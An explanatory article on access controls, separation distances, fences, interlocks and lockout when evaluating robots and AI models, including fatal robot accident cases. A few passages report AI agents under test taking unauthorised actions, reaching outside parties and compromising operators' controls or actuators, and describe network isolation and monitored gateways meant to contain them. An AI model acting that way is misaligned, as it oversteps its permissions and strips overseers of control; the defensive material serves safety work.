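# Physical and personnel access controls during the evaluation of AI and robotic systems

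## What is restricted during a test, and why

Access controls are the rules and devices that determine who may enter a test area or use the system under test. For a robot, they include fences, gates, light beams that stop the machine when interrupted, and rules about who may stand inside the test area. For an AI model, they include locked rooms, background checks and user accounts. Robot testers took most of their controls from factory safety, while AI developers took theirs largely from computer security and the handling of state secrets, so the two groups often use different terms for similar controls.

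An evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do, or how safely it does it, run to support a decision such as whether to release a model, buy a robot or take down a fence. Site acceptance testing is a routine example in factories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration advises employers to complete it before a robot first starts work, to confirm that the robot performs as expected with the site's power supply, neighbouring equipment and conditions. Looking for a loose wire in a prototype is not an evaluation in this sense, though it can injure people in the same ways.

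An organiser can separately restrict who enters the test area, how close people get to the machine, and who uses the system. A cleaner may enter a robot's enclosure at night, when the power is off, but may not operate the arm. An engineer may operate the arm from another city without ever going near it. A visitor may stand in the same hall if they stay several metres from the machine.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *access control* as granting or denying requests to use information and computing services, or to enter physical facilities. The definition doesn't mention distance, which computer security has little need to consider because a stolen password works from anywhere. The idea of restricting access by distance comes from machine safety, where half a metre may determine whether a robot arm hits someone.

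OSHA distinguishes several zones around an industrial robot. The maximum space is everything that the arm, its tool and its load can reach by design. Limiting devices, such as mechanical stops, reduce this to the restricted space. Within that is the operating space, which the arm actually uses for its programmed task. The safeguarded space is the area around the machine that people may enter only when protective measures make it safe. The difference between the operating space and the restricted space matters during a test because a faulty program can move the arm off its usual path, as far as the limiting devices allow. Someone who has watched the arm repeat one motion may wrongly assume that the rest of the floor is safe.

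### Three purposes

Evaluators restrict access to a test to prevent harm to people, damage to the system, leaks of its secrets, and disturbance of the measurement. For example, an industrial arm may run inside a fenced cell, and testers may be able to use an unreleased AI model only from a terminal in a locked room.

A fence around a robot arm keeps people out of its reach because the arm can break bones. It can strike a person, pin someone against a post or throw a part that its gripper fails to hold. OSHA warns that even robots built to carry only 3 kilograms can serve in very dangerous applications. Someone testing an AI model at a terminal is in no more bodily danger than anyone else at a desk. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, draws this contrast between digital systems and embodied ones, whose failures can lead directly to physical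 harm. Restrictions on a model mostly protect people elsewhere, such as the possible victims of someone who misuses it or the owners of computers that it might break into.

Secrecy is a greater concern with AI models than with robots, and it is much of the reason for testing models in a locked room. A competitor might photograph a robot arm's new gripper, or a careless guest might damage it, but the whole machine is too large to smuggle out in a pocket. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's rules. The testers may also be working with a version that has some of its refusals removed.

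People can also disturb the measurement, which is easier to overlook. A visitor who leans on the table can shift the part that the arm is about to pick up. A technician who nudges the part back into place can make a failure look like a success, so careful testers record every intervention, meaning any human action during a trial that stops, rescues, resets or helps the system. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty in laboratories where robots run experiments. A change in the signal can come from the specimen, from drift in the apparatus or from the measuring process itself, and the experimenter cannot always repeat the step to find out which, because many physical actions are irreversible. Keeping people out of the test area removes another possible cause of such changes.

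When a model is tested, the usual disturbance is a leak of the test questions. If they reach the people who train the model, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, which is held back from general view. The programme restricts access to the test data, though the model may already be on public sale.

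A control that serves one purpose may do nothing for another. A mesh fence keeps people out of the test area, but they can still film through it. A locked room keeps strangers away from the test questions, but an authorised tester can still remember them and repeat them outside. The purposes can also conflict. Keeping a test secret is easier with few witnesses and a closed door, but if a robot arm pins a technician, a colleague needs to be able to see in and enter quickly.

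### Why a test can be more dangerous than normal use

An evaluation often begins before anyone has found and fixed the worst faults, which is less common in ordinary use. OSHA describes assembly, installation and testing as the stages when workers first encounter a robot and errors in its design become apparent. It cites Swedish and Japanese studies that found many robot accidents happened during these stages rather than during normal operation. A wrong electrical or hydraulic connection may go unnoticed until the first test.

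Learned software adds to the uncertainty. *Safety of machinery* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization's draft revision of the basic international standard on machine design, lists unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI as a possible cause of malfunction, alongside failed components and ordinary software errors. The draft also cautions designers against treating a lack of past accidents as a sign of low risk. This caution is relevant to prototypes, which may have had no accidents only because they have hardly run.

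Testers also deliberately load a robot arm to its limit, run it at full speed and put obstacles in its way, because a trial well inside the limits gives little information about where they lie. With an AI model, they request help with an attack or set tasks at the edge of its ability. A tester may create such conditions all day, while normal users encounter them only occasionally.

Protective features may also be off. When someone has to repair or adjust a robot with the power on, OSHA recommends manual mode, in which a person directs the motion from a portable control, but notes that some of the safeguards of automatic operation may then be inactive. When designers estimate risk, ISO requires them to include tasks that involve suspending protective measures. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, reported that OpenAI had deliberately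 left off the usual safeguards against higher-risk cyber activity for one test of its models' maximum capability. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so a developer who wants to measure that has to remove them.

An uninformed visitor is a particular problem during a test. OSHA lists unauthorised access as a separate hazard because the person who enters may not know the dangers, the safeguards or whether those safeguards are active. Which safeguards are active can change within a day in a test cell, while in a production cell it stays much the same from week to week.

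However, a test can be safer for the people nearby than ordinary use, because it has a set start time, a short list of people present and, if the organisers are careful, someone whose job is to stop it. When a robot works in a shop, customers walk past it without having agreed to be near it.

### Severity, exposure and avoidance

Risk assessment is how people judge how much danger a machine presents and whether they need to reduce it. In the simplest form, they consider how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how likely they are to avoid it. ISO defines risk as a combination of the severity of harm and its probability, which depends on exposure, the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, and also how likely a hazardous event is to occur, such as an arm moving when it should be still.

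Even estimating the severity of an injury takes some judgement. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), an Indian edition of an ISO guide, gives the example of a cut, which can kill if it turns septic or opens an artery, though death is unlikely. An assessor who considers only the worst outcome or only the most likely one will misjudge the risk. The guide therefore recommends estimating the risk for several representative severities and using the highest result.

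For a sudden injury, a rough calculation shows how the other elements fit together:

injuries per hour = dangerous movements per hour × share of time that someone is within reach × chance that the person fails to get clear

Suppose an arm under test makes one dangerous movement in every ten hours of running, a technician is within reach for six minutes of each hour, and the technician gets clear half the time. The expected injury rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 per hour, or one injury in 200 hours. If a gate that stops the arm whenever it opens cuts the time someone is within reach of the moving arm to a thousandth of the total, the rate drops to one injury in 20,000 hours, even though the arm makes dangerous movements as often as before and would hit as hard.

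Access control works mainly by reducing exposure. ISO breaks exposure down into the need for access, the nature of the access, the time spent in the danger zone, the number of people who enter and how often they enter. A test organiser can act on all of these. For example, moving the control desk outside the fence removes a need to enter, making five small adjustments in one visit reduces the frequency, and sending in one technician instead of three reduces the number of people. The other elements of risk are harder to change without changing the test. Severity depends on the arm's mass, speed and tool, so slowing the arm to reduce severity would change what is being evaluated. The rate of dangerous movements is often what the evaluators want to measure.

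Access restrictions also make it somewhat easier for people to avoid harm. Greater distance gives them more time to react, and admitting only trained people limits access to those most likely to notice trouble. But ISO does not accept training as a substitute for safer design or safeguards where these are practicable, and it tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on people's skill and conduct.

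The calculation can be inaccurate for tests because it treats dangerous movements and human presence as independent, when people often go in because the machine has jammed or behaved oddly. Six minutes an hour beside an arm that has just done something unexplained is riskier than six minutes chosen at random. An estimate therefore has to account for why people enter as well as how long they stay.

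ISO wrote its draft for harm to persons but notes that the same process can be used for other risks, such as damage to property or the environment. If the process is applied loosely to an AI model, exposure depends on how many people can give the model instructions and how many outside systems it can reach, and controlling who enters the test area affects only the number of people.

### Physical and network isolation

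Physical isolation puts walls, fences or empty space between a system and people. Network isolation cuts or limits the connections through which a system can send and receive data. The strictest form is an air gap, in which the computer has no outside connection. A looser form permits connections only to destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist.

Locking the test room does not contain a model that can reach the internet. The model often runs on servers in a data centre while the room holds only a terminal, so the lock restricts the testers but not the model's connections. Models under test did reach outside systems in 2026. A security executive wrote in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that between July and October four laboratories had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action, about half of them involving an outside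 party.

Network isolation alone does not protect a computer in an open office from anyone who can walk up to it with a portable drive. High-security tests of models therefore need both network isolation and physical access controls, and different people usually manage each.

Robots also need both physical and network isolation. A fence keeps passers-by away from a robot arm, but if the controller accepts remote commands, someone outside the building can start the arm while a technician is inside the fence. ISO treats a cybersecurity breach as a possible trigger for a hazardous event, and asks designers to identify where safety functions share a system with other machine functions, especially where the machine allows remote access. If the circuit that stops the arm when the gate opens depends on the same software as the machine's other functions, an intruder who controls that software may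 be able to disable the stop.

An AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, can cause the same trouble from within. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST issued in October 2026 jointly with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, uses the government's new official term for AI in its title. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. It recommends a strict allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The agencies' examples of such incidents include agents that manipulate physical actuators, the motors and valves that move a machine, in unauthorised ways. Where a model controls a robot, whoever controls physical access to the test therefore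 also needs to know what the robot is connected to.

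## How far away people must stay

A robot arm needs time to stop, and a person walking towards it keeps moving during that time. The separation distance is the shortest distance between the two at which the arm can still stop before contact. Engineers calculate it from the person's speed, the arm's stopping time, and allowances for reach and measurement error. The calculation works well for an arm bolted to the floor. It needs more care when a learned controller moves the arm. For a robot that can fall over, it leaves out the main danger, which is the fall itself.

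### Fixed sensors

Suppose that an arm works behind a light curtain, a set of light beams that stops the arm when someone interrupts them. The curtain must stand far enough away that nobody who walks or reaches through it can touch the arm before it stops. In the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards, the basic formula was:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance from the sensor to the hazard zone, the space in which the robot arm can hurt someone. K is the speed at which the person approaches. T is the time from detection until the danger has ended, including the electronics' response and the braking. C is how far a person's hand or arm can get past the sensor before the sensor responds.

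ISO (2024) replaced that edition with a longer one, in which reach and measurement error have separate terms:

S = K × T + D + Z

D is the reaching distance, such as the length of forearm that can pass between two beams, and Z covers application-specific errors, such as sensor imprecision. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives K as 2,000 mm per second for a moving hand or arm and 1,600 mm per second for walking. If the higher value gives a distance over 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but the result must still be at least 500 mm. The distance can never be less than 100 mm.

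Designers can measure T on a new machine, taking the highest of ten readings, or calculate it by adding the control system's response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. At walking speed, every extra 0.1 seconds adds 160 mm to the required distance. If a worn brake takes 0.2 seconds longer to stop the machine, a sensor installed at the minimum distance is now 320 mm too close.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through an example with a camera system that hangs above a robot and monitors a cylinder of space around it. The robot stops 0.3 seconds after the system detects someone, and a person can walk 480 mm in that time. The rest of the distance depends on how small an object the system can detect. A system that detects objects 55 mm across will usually notice an upper arm, so only a forearm and hand can get through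 unnoticed, which adds 388 mm. DGUV adds another 50 mm for error in locating the person, and 55 mm because an object may have to be fully inside the monitored space before the system detects it reliably:

S = 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 mm

A system that detects only objects of 70 mm or more can miss an outstretched arm, so the reaching distance rises to 850 mm and the total to 1,450 mm. If the system detects only objects of 200 mm or more, which is enough to detect a body, the total is 1,580 mm. Replacing the 200 mm system with the 70 mm one shortens the distance by only 130 mm, while going from 70 mm to 55 mm shortens it by 477 mm. For a test organiser with a small hall, the 477 mm reduction may be more useful than a faster brake.

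If people can get past a sensor in several ways, ISO requires the designer to consider reaching over, through, around and under it, and to use the largest distance that results. Adding a generous margin to that distance can be counterproductive. DGUV's researchers found that some people working beside monitored zones kept well clear of the boundary, while others took the quickest route and accepted that they would sometimes trigger a stop, if the delay was short. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard so that people have less reason to bypass it.

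The formula also has limits that matter when visitors attend a test. ISO intends it for people aged 14 and over, and does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1.2 m in the 0.3 seconds of DGUV's example, instead of 0.48 m. ISO also excludes thrown parts. If a gripper can lose hold of a part at speed, the organiser needs a solid barrier between the robot and the audience, however far back the sensor is.

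### Speed and separation monitoring

A fixed line is of little use when a person has to work beside the robot during the test. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows, stops or changes course whenever the distance becomes too short for its current speed. ISO set out the method in its 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. It later moved most of that document into ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of its main standard for industrial robots.

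The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and program, can be collaborative. A light, slow arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

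Sh is the distance the person covers from the moment of measurement until the robot has stopped. Sr is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and Ss is the distance it covers while braking. C is again an allowance for reach, Zd is the error in the person's measured position, and Zr is the error in the robot's. Zr is usually tiny, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats it as negligible at about 0.1 mm for a typical arm. Zd depends on the scanner's resolution and on how well several scans line up.

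In one example, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.4 seconds. The allowances for reach and error total 0.2 metres.

- The person walks for the whole 0.5 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m before it brakes.
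- While braking, the robot's average speed is half its starting speed, so it covers 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m.

With the allowances, the separation distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m. The person's own walking accounts for more than half of it. Slowing the robot helps mostly because a slower robot stops sooner and leaves the person less time to approach. If the brakes are equally strong at every speed, the figures change as follows:

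| Robot speed | Braking time | Person covers | Robot covers | Allowances | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 1.00 m | 0.20 m | 2.64 m |

Doubling the speed from 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second slightly more than doubles the distance. Real robot arms don't brake evenly, and a heavy load or outstretched position can lengthen the stop, so braking figures should come from tests under the worst conditions the evaluation will include.

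### NIST's testbed

NIST researchers built one of the early working systems for speed and separation monitoring while ISO was still drafting the specification. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a seven-axis arm hung from an overhead rail, with two laser scanners facing each other about 5 m apart. The scanners swept a plane 0.4 m above the floor, below the arm's travel, so the software could treat anything moving in that plane as an object to avoid. The software grouped the laser readings into legs and the legs into people, and estimated each person's position and speed.

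The software represented the robot as four circles, at the tool, forearm, elbow and base, and each person as one circle. It stopped the arm when the distance between a person's circle and any of the robot's circles was shorter than ISO's draft formula required, and restarted it automatically once the distance was large enough again. The robot's existing safety design required someone to press a button after such a stop, so the team had to write its own interface to the controller.

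The researchers measured the system's reaction time and the arm's worst-case deceleration, and used both in the formula. To test the whole system, they rolled a mannequin towards the moving arm and measured whether the arm stopped completely before the gap fell below a set minimum, made up of the sizes of the robot and the person and the uncertainty in their positions. The mannequin could still be moving when the arm stopped, so a separate measurement system tracked a target on each at the same time. The mannequin had human-like legs, correctly spaced, but did not walk, so the trials tested the stopping calculation better than they tested the software's ability to follow a real gait.

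The draft specification allowed two ways to choose the speeds. With fixed speeds, the NIST system assumed that a person always approached at 2.0 metres per second, faster than the walking speed in ISO 13855. With measured speeds, the required distance shrank when the person slowed down, which saved space during a test but relied on people not changing speed suddenly. In the example above, a person who stands still would need a gap of only 0.5 m. But if someone standing 0.6 m from the arm suddenly walks towards it, the required distance jumps to 1.3 m, and the arm may not be able to stop in time.

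Szabo and colleagues' scanners could also miss people. One person could hide another from both lasers. The team wrote software to identify the hidden regions, but had not yet connected it to the part of the system that stopped the arm. The tracker also ignored any area that held a fixed object when the operator recorded the background, so if someone later moved a crate, a person could stand where it had been without being detected. In a test hall, where people move equipment between trials, someone would have to record the background again after each move.

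The NIST system was a research prototype without safety certification, and the team considered it unsuitable for real use. Someone who installs a certified system still has to test it in place. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, gives the example of a picking robot with a fence on three sides and a laser scanner on the fourth. A part slips out of the gripper, and the operator instinctively steps in to pick it up. The tester checks that the robot stops before the operator comes closer than the minimum distance. The protocol covers distance along a single line, so a workplace that people can approach from several sides needs further tests.

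### Which robot speed to assume

When a robot arm repeats a written program, an engineer can find its top speed by looking up the fastest movement in the program. The NIST team used the programmed speed for its fixed-speed calculation. A learned controller, such as a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands, has no such list of movements. The robot may move faster in an evaluation than it did in earlier trials, because evaluations often put it in new situations.

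The assumed speed should therefore be either the hardware's maximum or a lower limit that a separate safety system enforces. Using the speed the developers expect would make people's safety depend on the behaviour under test. If they expect 0.5 metres per second but the motors can reach 2.0, the table above gives a distance of 0.78 m for the expected speed and 2.64 m for the maximum. Someone standing 1 m away would be safe only as long as the controller behaved as expected.

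Calculating the distance from the hardware's maximum speed is simple and needs no extra equipment, but it can keep people too far away to take part in the test. A speed limiter lets them come closer. ISO 10218-2 includes speed-limit monitoring among a robot application's safety functions. For a learned controller, the limiter should measure the arm's actual movement and be able to stop the arm independently of the controller. The NIST prototype could slow its arm by monitoring the commanded speed inside the robot's own controller. This was adequate for an experiment with a known program, but a fault in that controller could have affected both the movement and the speed limit.

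A limiter also takes time to act, and the arm can speed up in the meantime. Pilz explains that the formula for moving hazards in ISO's 2024 edition includes a term for acceleration during the control system's response. Suppose the arm from the earlier example has just reached its limit of 1.0 metre per second when a person comes into range, and a faulty command keeps accelerating it at 5 metres per second squared for the 0.1 seconds before the brakes engage. It is then moving at 1.5 metres per second and needs another 0.6 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.12 m and the robot about 0.58 m, so with the same allowances the separation distance is about 1.9 m instead of 1.3 m. If the organisers use the limit as the robot's speed, they need to show that the arm cannot exceed it by much.

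Using learned software to detect people raises a similar problem. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* proposes using deep learning to locate people in a shared workspace and letting the robot speed up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. This shortens the robot's working cycle. But if the network misses a person, the robot may move at top speed close to them, so the safety case has to include the network's rate of missed detections.

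### Robots that can fall

A stopped robot can be dangerous, which none of the calculations so far account for. An arm bolted to the floor is mostly harmless once it stops, though it can still trap someone. A two-legged robot balances by constantly moving its joints, so it may topple if someone cuts the power.

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, point out that locking the joints does not solve this, because a frozen pose generally has to be treated as unstable. They found that most robot safety standards assume a fixed or statically stable base. The humanoids in their survey average 163 cm and 66 kg. John Keilman reported in a 2026 Wall Street Journal story, republished by Mint, that some models are approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Their makers told him they knew of no one who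 had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

A simple model gives an idea of the forces involved. Treat an 80 kg robot, 1.8 m tall, as a uniform rod that starts upright and topples about its feet. Its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, so the fall releases

E = m × g × h = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 joules

All of this becomes rotation. For a rod turning about one end, the speed of the other end just before it reaches the floor is

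v = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8) ≈ 7.3 metres per second

The head therefore lands faster than an object dropped from the same height, which would reach about 5.9 metres per second. The robot's mass doesn't affect the head's speed, so a lighter robot of the same height falls just as fast, though with less energy.

The model is crude. A real robot bends at the knees and hips, its feet may slip, and its thickness keeps its centre of mass above the floor, all of which tend to reduce the energy of the fall. A robot that is already walking or carrying a load at chest height has more energy. The robot would hit a standing person before reaching full speed, and that person would absorb only part of its energy. The 700-joule figure gives a sense of scale but does not predict an injury.

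The fall zone is the area that a toppling robot can hit. For the rod, it is a circle 1.8 m in radius around the feet. Raised arms and anything the robot is holding extend it. If the robot takes a few steps to recover its balance before it falls, the circle moves with it. Distances measured from the robot's arms or body while it is upright do not account for falls, and ISO 13855 does not cover falls under gravity.

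The safe distance also depends on how long the fall takes. The rod, starting at rest with a five-degree lean, needs about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor. That may be long enough for an alert person to step back, but someone walking towards the robot can cover 2 m in that time. If a sensor detects a person approaching and the safety system cuts the robot's power after 0.1 seconds, the robot is not lying on the floor until 1.4 seconds after detection. Applying the fixed-sensor formula to that whole period, the sensor would have to detect people 1.6 × 1.4 + 1.8 ≈ 4 m from the robot's feet. No standard prescribes this calculation, but it shows why a stop that works for an arm can be a poor choice for a humanoid.

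The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down before it switches off. This depends on the balance controller, which may be what has failed. Prather and Keller add that the movements a robot makes to save itself, such as throwing out an arm, can create new hazards, which most safety standards forbid during a stop. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Keilman that its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A robot that collapses this way would have a smaller fall zone than the rod. A test organiser would want to see it do so repeatedly, with different faults and in different poses, before letting people stand closer.

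Engineers have no agreed way to provide that evidence. They usually rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, which suits a relay or a brake. Prather and Keller argue that this measure does not suit balance well, because a robot's chance of staying up depends on its movements and surroundings, and it can fall even when no part has failed. They found no standard test methods for the ability to recover balance. Until such methods exist, the cautious course is to assume that the robot will fall during the test and to keep everyone out of the fall zone.

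Some companies avoid the problem by changing the machine or its surroundings. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery and electronics low down. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. As of late 2026, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is a committee draft, so the experts responsible for it are reviewing the text and can still change it. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, said that experts could not easily agree on what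 a humanoid is. They instead grouped the robots by how they stay upright.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin gave a target date of about May 2028, which is quick for a standard of this kind, and Keilman also reported mid-2028.

Even then, the standard will leave gaps for people who run tests. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover how far back an audience should stand at a demonstration. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, though developers may steer a prototype by hand in its first trials. This first part deals with the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on how to integrate such robots into a workplace, where the distances to people would have to be worked out.

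### When contact cannot be avoided

In some tests, a robot has to come within a person's reach, for example to hand tools to a technician. A separation distance calculated from the walking speeds and stopping times above would require the robot to stop long before the handover. For such cases ISO allows power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person but cannot press or strike with a force beyond set limits. ISO 10218-2 has one annex of contact limits and another on how to check that a robot application stays within them.

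ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot bumps into a part of the body that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it pins that part against something, such as a table. When a person is pinned, the force lasts until the robot backs off or someone frees them. A hand can therefore be at more risk between a slow robot arm and a hard surface than in front of a faster one in open space.

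For a bump, the energy available to cause injury depends on the moving masses and the square of the speed:

E = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the effective mass of the moving part of the robot and m₂ is the effective mass of the body part it hits. If m₁ is 10 kg for an arm and m₂ is 40 kg for a torso, μ is 8 kg. The energy is 4 joules at 1.0 metre per second and 1 joule at 0.5 metres per second. The contact area also matters, because the same force does more damage through the corner of a metal part than through a padded surface. Testers therefore have to check the limits again whenever they change the tool or the workpiece.

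Letting people work within reach of a robot usually means slowing it down. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, engineers typically hold the robot to a constant speed that would be acceptable in the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace. If the head is the most vulnerable part that the arm could hit, the arm moves slowly even when only a hand is near. A team can recover some of the lost time by using separation monitoring while people are at a distance and contact limits when they come close. Because the robot runs at different speeds near people and alone, its performance in each condition is a separate evaluation result.

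Contact limits on a robot's arm do little to protect people if the robot falls. The fall in the rod model involves 700 joules, about 175 times the energy of the 4-joule bump. That energy comes from the robot's weight and height, so limiting motor force can't reduce it. ISO 10218-2 is also written for settings where the people nearby are working adults, so it gives no basis for letting a child or a frail visitor touch the machine. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed, and note that the current standard for collaborative applications doesn't cover this.

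## Fences, gates and sensors around a test cell

A test organiser who lacks the space to keep everyone at a distance can enclose the robot in a cell. A typical cell has a fence on most sides, a gate for people and a few openings for parts. The cell protects people well while they stay outside, but eventually someone has to go in to pick up a dropped part or find out why the arm has stopped. Robots have killed several people who went in for such reasons.

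### The fence

A fixed guard is a panel or fence that people can remove only with tools. It has no switch or circuit that can fail, and a solid panel can stop a part the gripper throws. But it protects people only if they cannot get over, under, around or through it.

In July 1984, a robot at a US die-casting company pinned an operator against a steel post, and he died five days later. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, investigated. Its *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a safety rail with an interlocked gate, which has a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. There was a 32-inch (81 cm) opening on one side of the gate and a 19-inch (48 cm) opening at the other end of the rail. The operator either climbed the rail or walked through a gap, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air gun. In a separate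 alert, NIOSH noted that no other presence-sensing device was working, so the robot kept running when he went in.

The layout deserves more weight than NIOSH gave it when it suggested that the operator's own behaviour may have been the major factor. He had 15 years' experience, had finished a robot course about three weeks earlier, and had gone into the running cell before despite his colleagues' warnings. But the gaps let him walk in without stopping the robot, while entering through the gate would have stopped it. The company later closed the gaps with a fence that, according to NIOSH, made unauthorised entry impossible.

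A full fence does not always keep people out of a running test cell. SafetyNow, a safety training provider, reproduces an OSHA account of a death in March 2004 in a cell that held a robot and two testing machines. Solid walls enclosed three sides and a chain-link fence the fourth, and the gates had interlocks. An employee got in while the system was running, and the fixture on the robot's arm crushed the employee's head or neck against a testing machine. The gates were still closed afterwards, and the employee may have climbed the fence or crawled through the openings where a conveyor carried products out.

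In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, jumped over a safety fence to repair a robot arm. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). Urada accidentally started the robot, and it crushed him. The plant later put man-high fences around its two other robots.

### Gates and presence sensing

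The simplest interlocked gate has no lock. Anyone can open it at any time, and opening it trips a switch that stops the arm. This is adequate if the arm stops before the person can reach it. For a heavy arm that takes 1.5 seconds to stop, the gate must be at least 2.4 m away.

If the gate is so close that someone could reach the arm before it stops, the designer can add guard locking, a bolt that holds the gate shut until the arm has stopped. The lock also prevents anyone from ruining a long trial by opening the gate partway through. Most such locks use a spring to hold the bolt and electricity to release it, so the gate stays locked in a power cut and needs an inside handle that works without power. A lock held by electricity and released by a spring won't trap anyone, but in a power cut it unlocks the gate while the arm may still be slowing down.

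Presence sensors suit openings that people or parts pass through often. A light curtain covers an upright opening. A laser scanner sweeps a beam horizontally over the floor and can cover an irregular area, while a pressure mat reacts to a person's weight.

These devices also differ in whether they keep detecting a person who has entered the cell. A light curtain detects a person only while they are in the beams, so after they have walked through, the control system has to keep the arm stopped until someone resets it. A scanner or mat that covers the floor inside the cell can keep detecting the person, although a crate may hide them from the scanner, and they may stand on a machine base instead of the mat.

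Designers can also mute a light curtain, which means suspending it automatically for a moment so that a pallet can pass. If the timing or the extra sensors are badly chosen, a person can walk in beside the pallet without stopping the arm.

### One entry from start to finish

Suppose that a camera inside a fenced cell starts to give blurred pictures during a trial, and a technician has to wipe the lens.

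The technician first presses a request button beside the gate. The robot finishes its current movement or slows to a halt, keeping hold of the part in its gripper. An emergency stop would also halt the robot, but stopping suddenly can strain the arm and lose the robot's place in the program, so it is a poor choice for routine entry. If the program has frozen and does not respond to the request, the gate stays locked. This is safe but delays the work, and the technician then needs to use the emergency stop.

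A safety circuit releases the gate's bolt once the arm is still. Like a speed limiter, this circuit should measure the arm's actual movement. If it releases the bolt too early, the gate switch still cuts power to the motors when someone opens the gate.

The technician then turns off the main disconnect switch and locks it in the off position with a padlock to which only they have the key. This is called lockout. If three people go in, each adds a lock, and nobody can restore the power until all three have removed theirs. The technician also presses the start button to check that they have locked the right switch.

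OSHA warns that capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can hold energy after the power is off, and that a robot arm may drop if a hydraulic line loses pressure. The technician therefore has to lower or prop up the arm, and release any pressure, before reaching under it.

Lockout protects people only if they use it before they enter. In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, entered an automated parts store while a one-ton robotic vehicle inside could still move, and the vehicle killed him. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that Williams had entered the storage area to investigate a malfunction, while Posch writes that he went to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system had a fault.

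The system did have a lockout. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), a Michigan Supreme Court opinion, describes the argument by Litton, the manufacturer, that Ford had agreed to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. The court ruled only that Litton could not recover its costs from Ford, and did not decide whether Ford had broken such an agreement. A jury had awarded Williams's estate $10 million against Litton, which settled for less.

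A stopped machine can also seem safe to enter without lockout. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) reports that Regina Allen Elsea, aged 20, entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault after the assembly line had stopped. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. According to the trade magazine ISHN, OSHA cited her workplace, Ajin USA, for violations that included letting workers enter a robotic cell without shutting it down and securing its stored energy.

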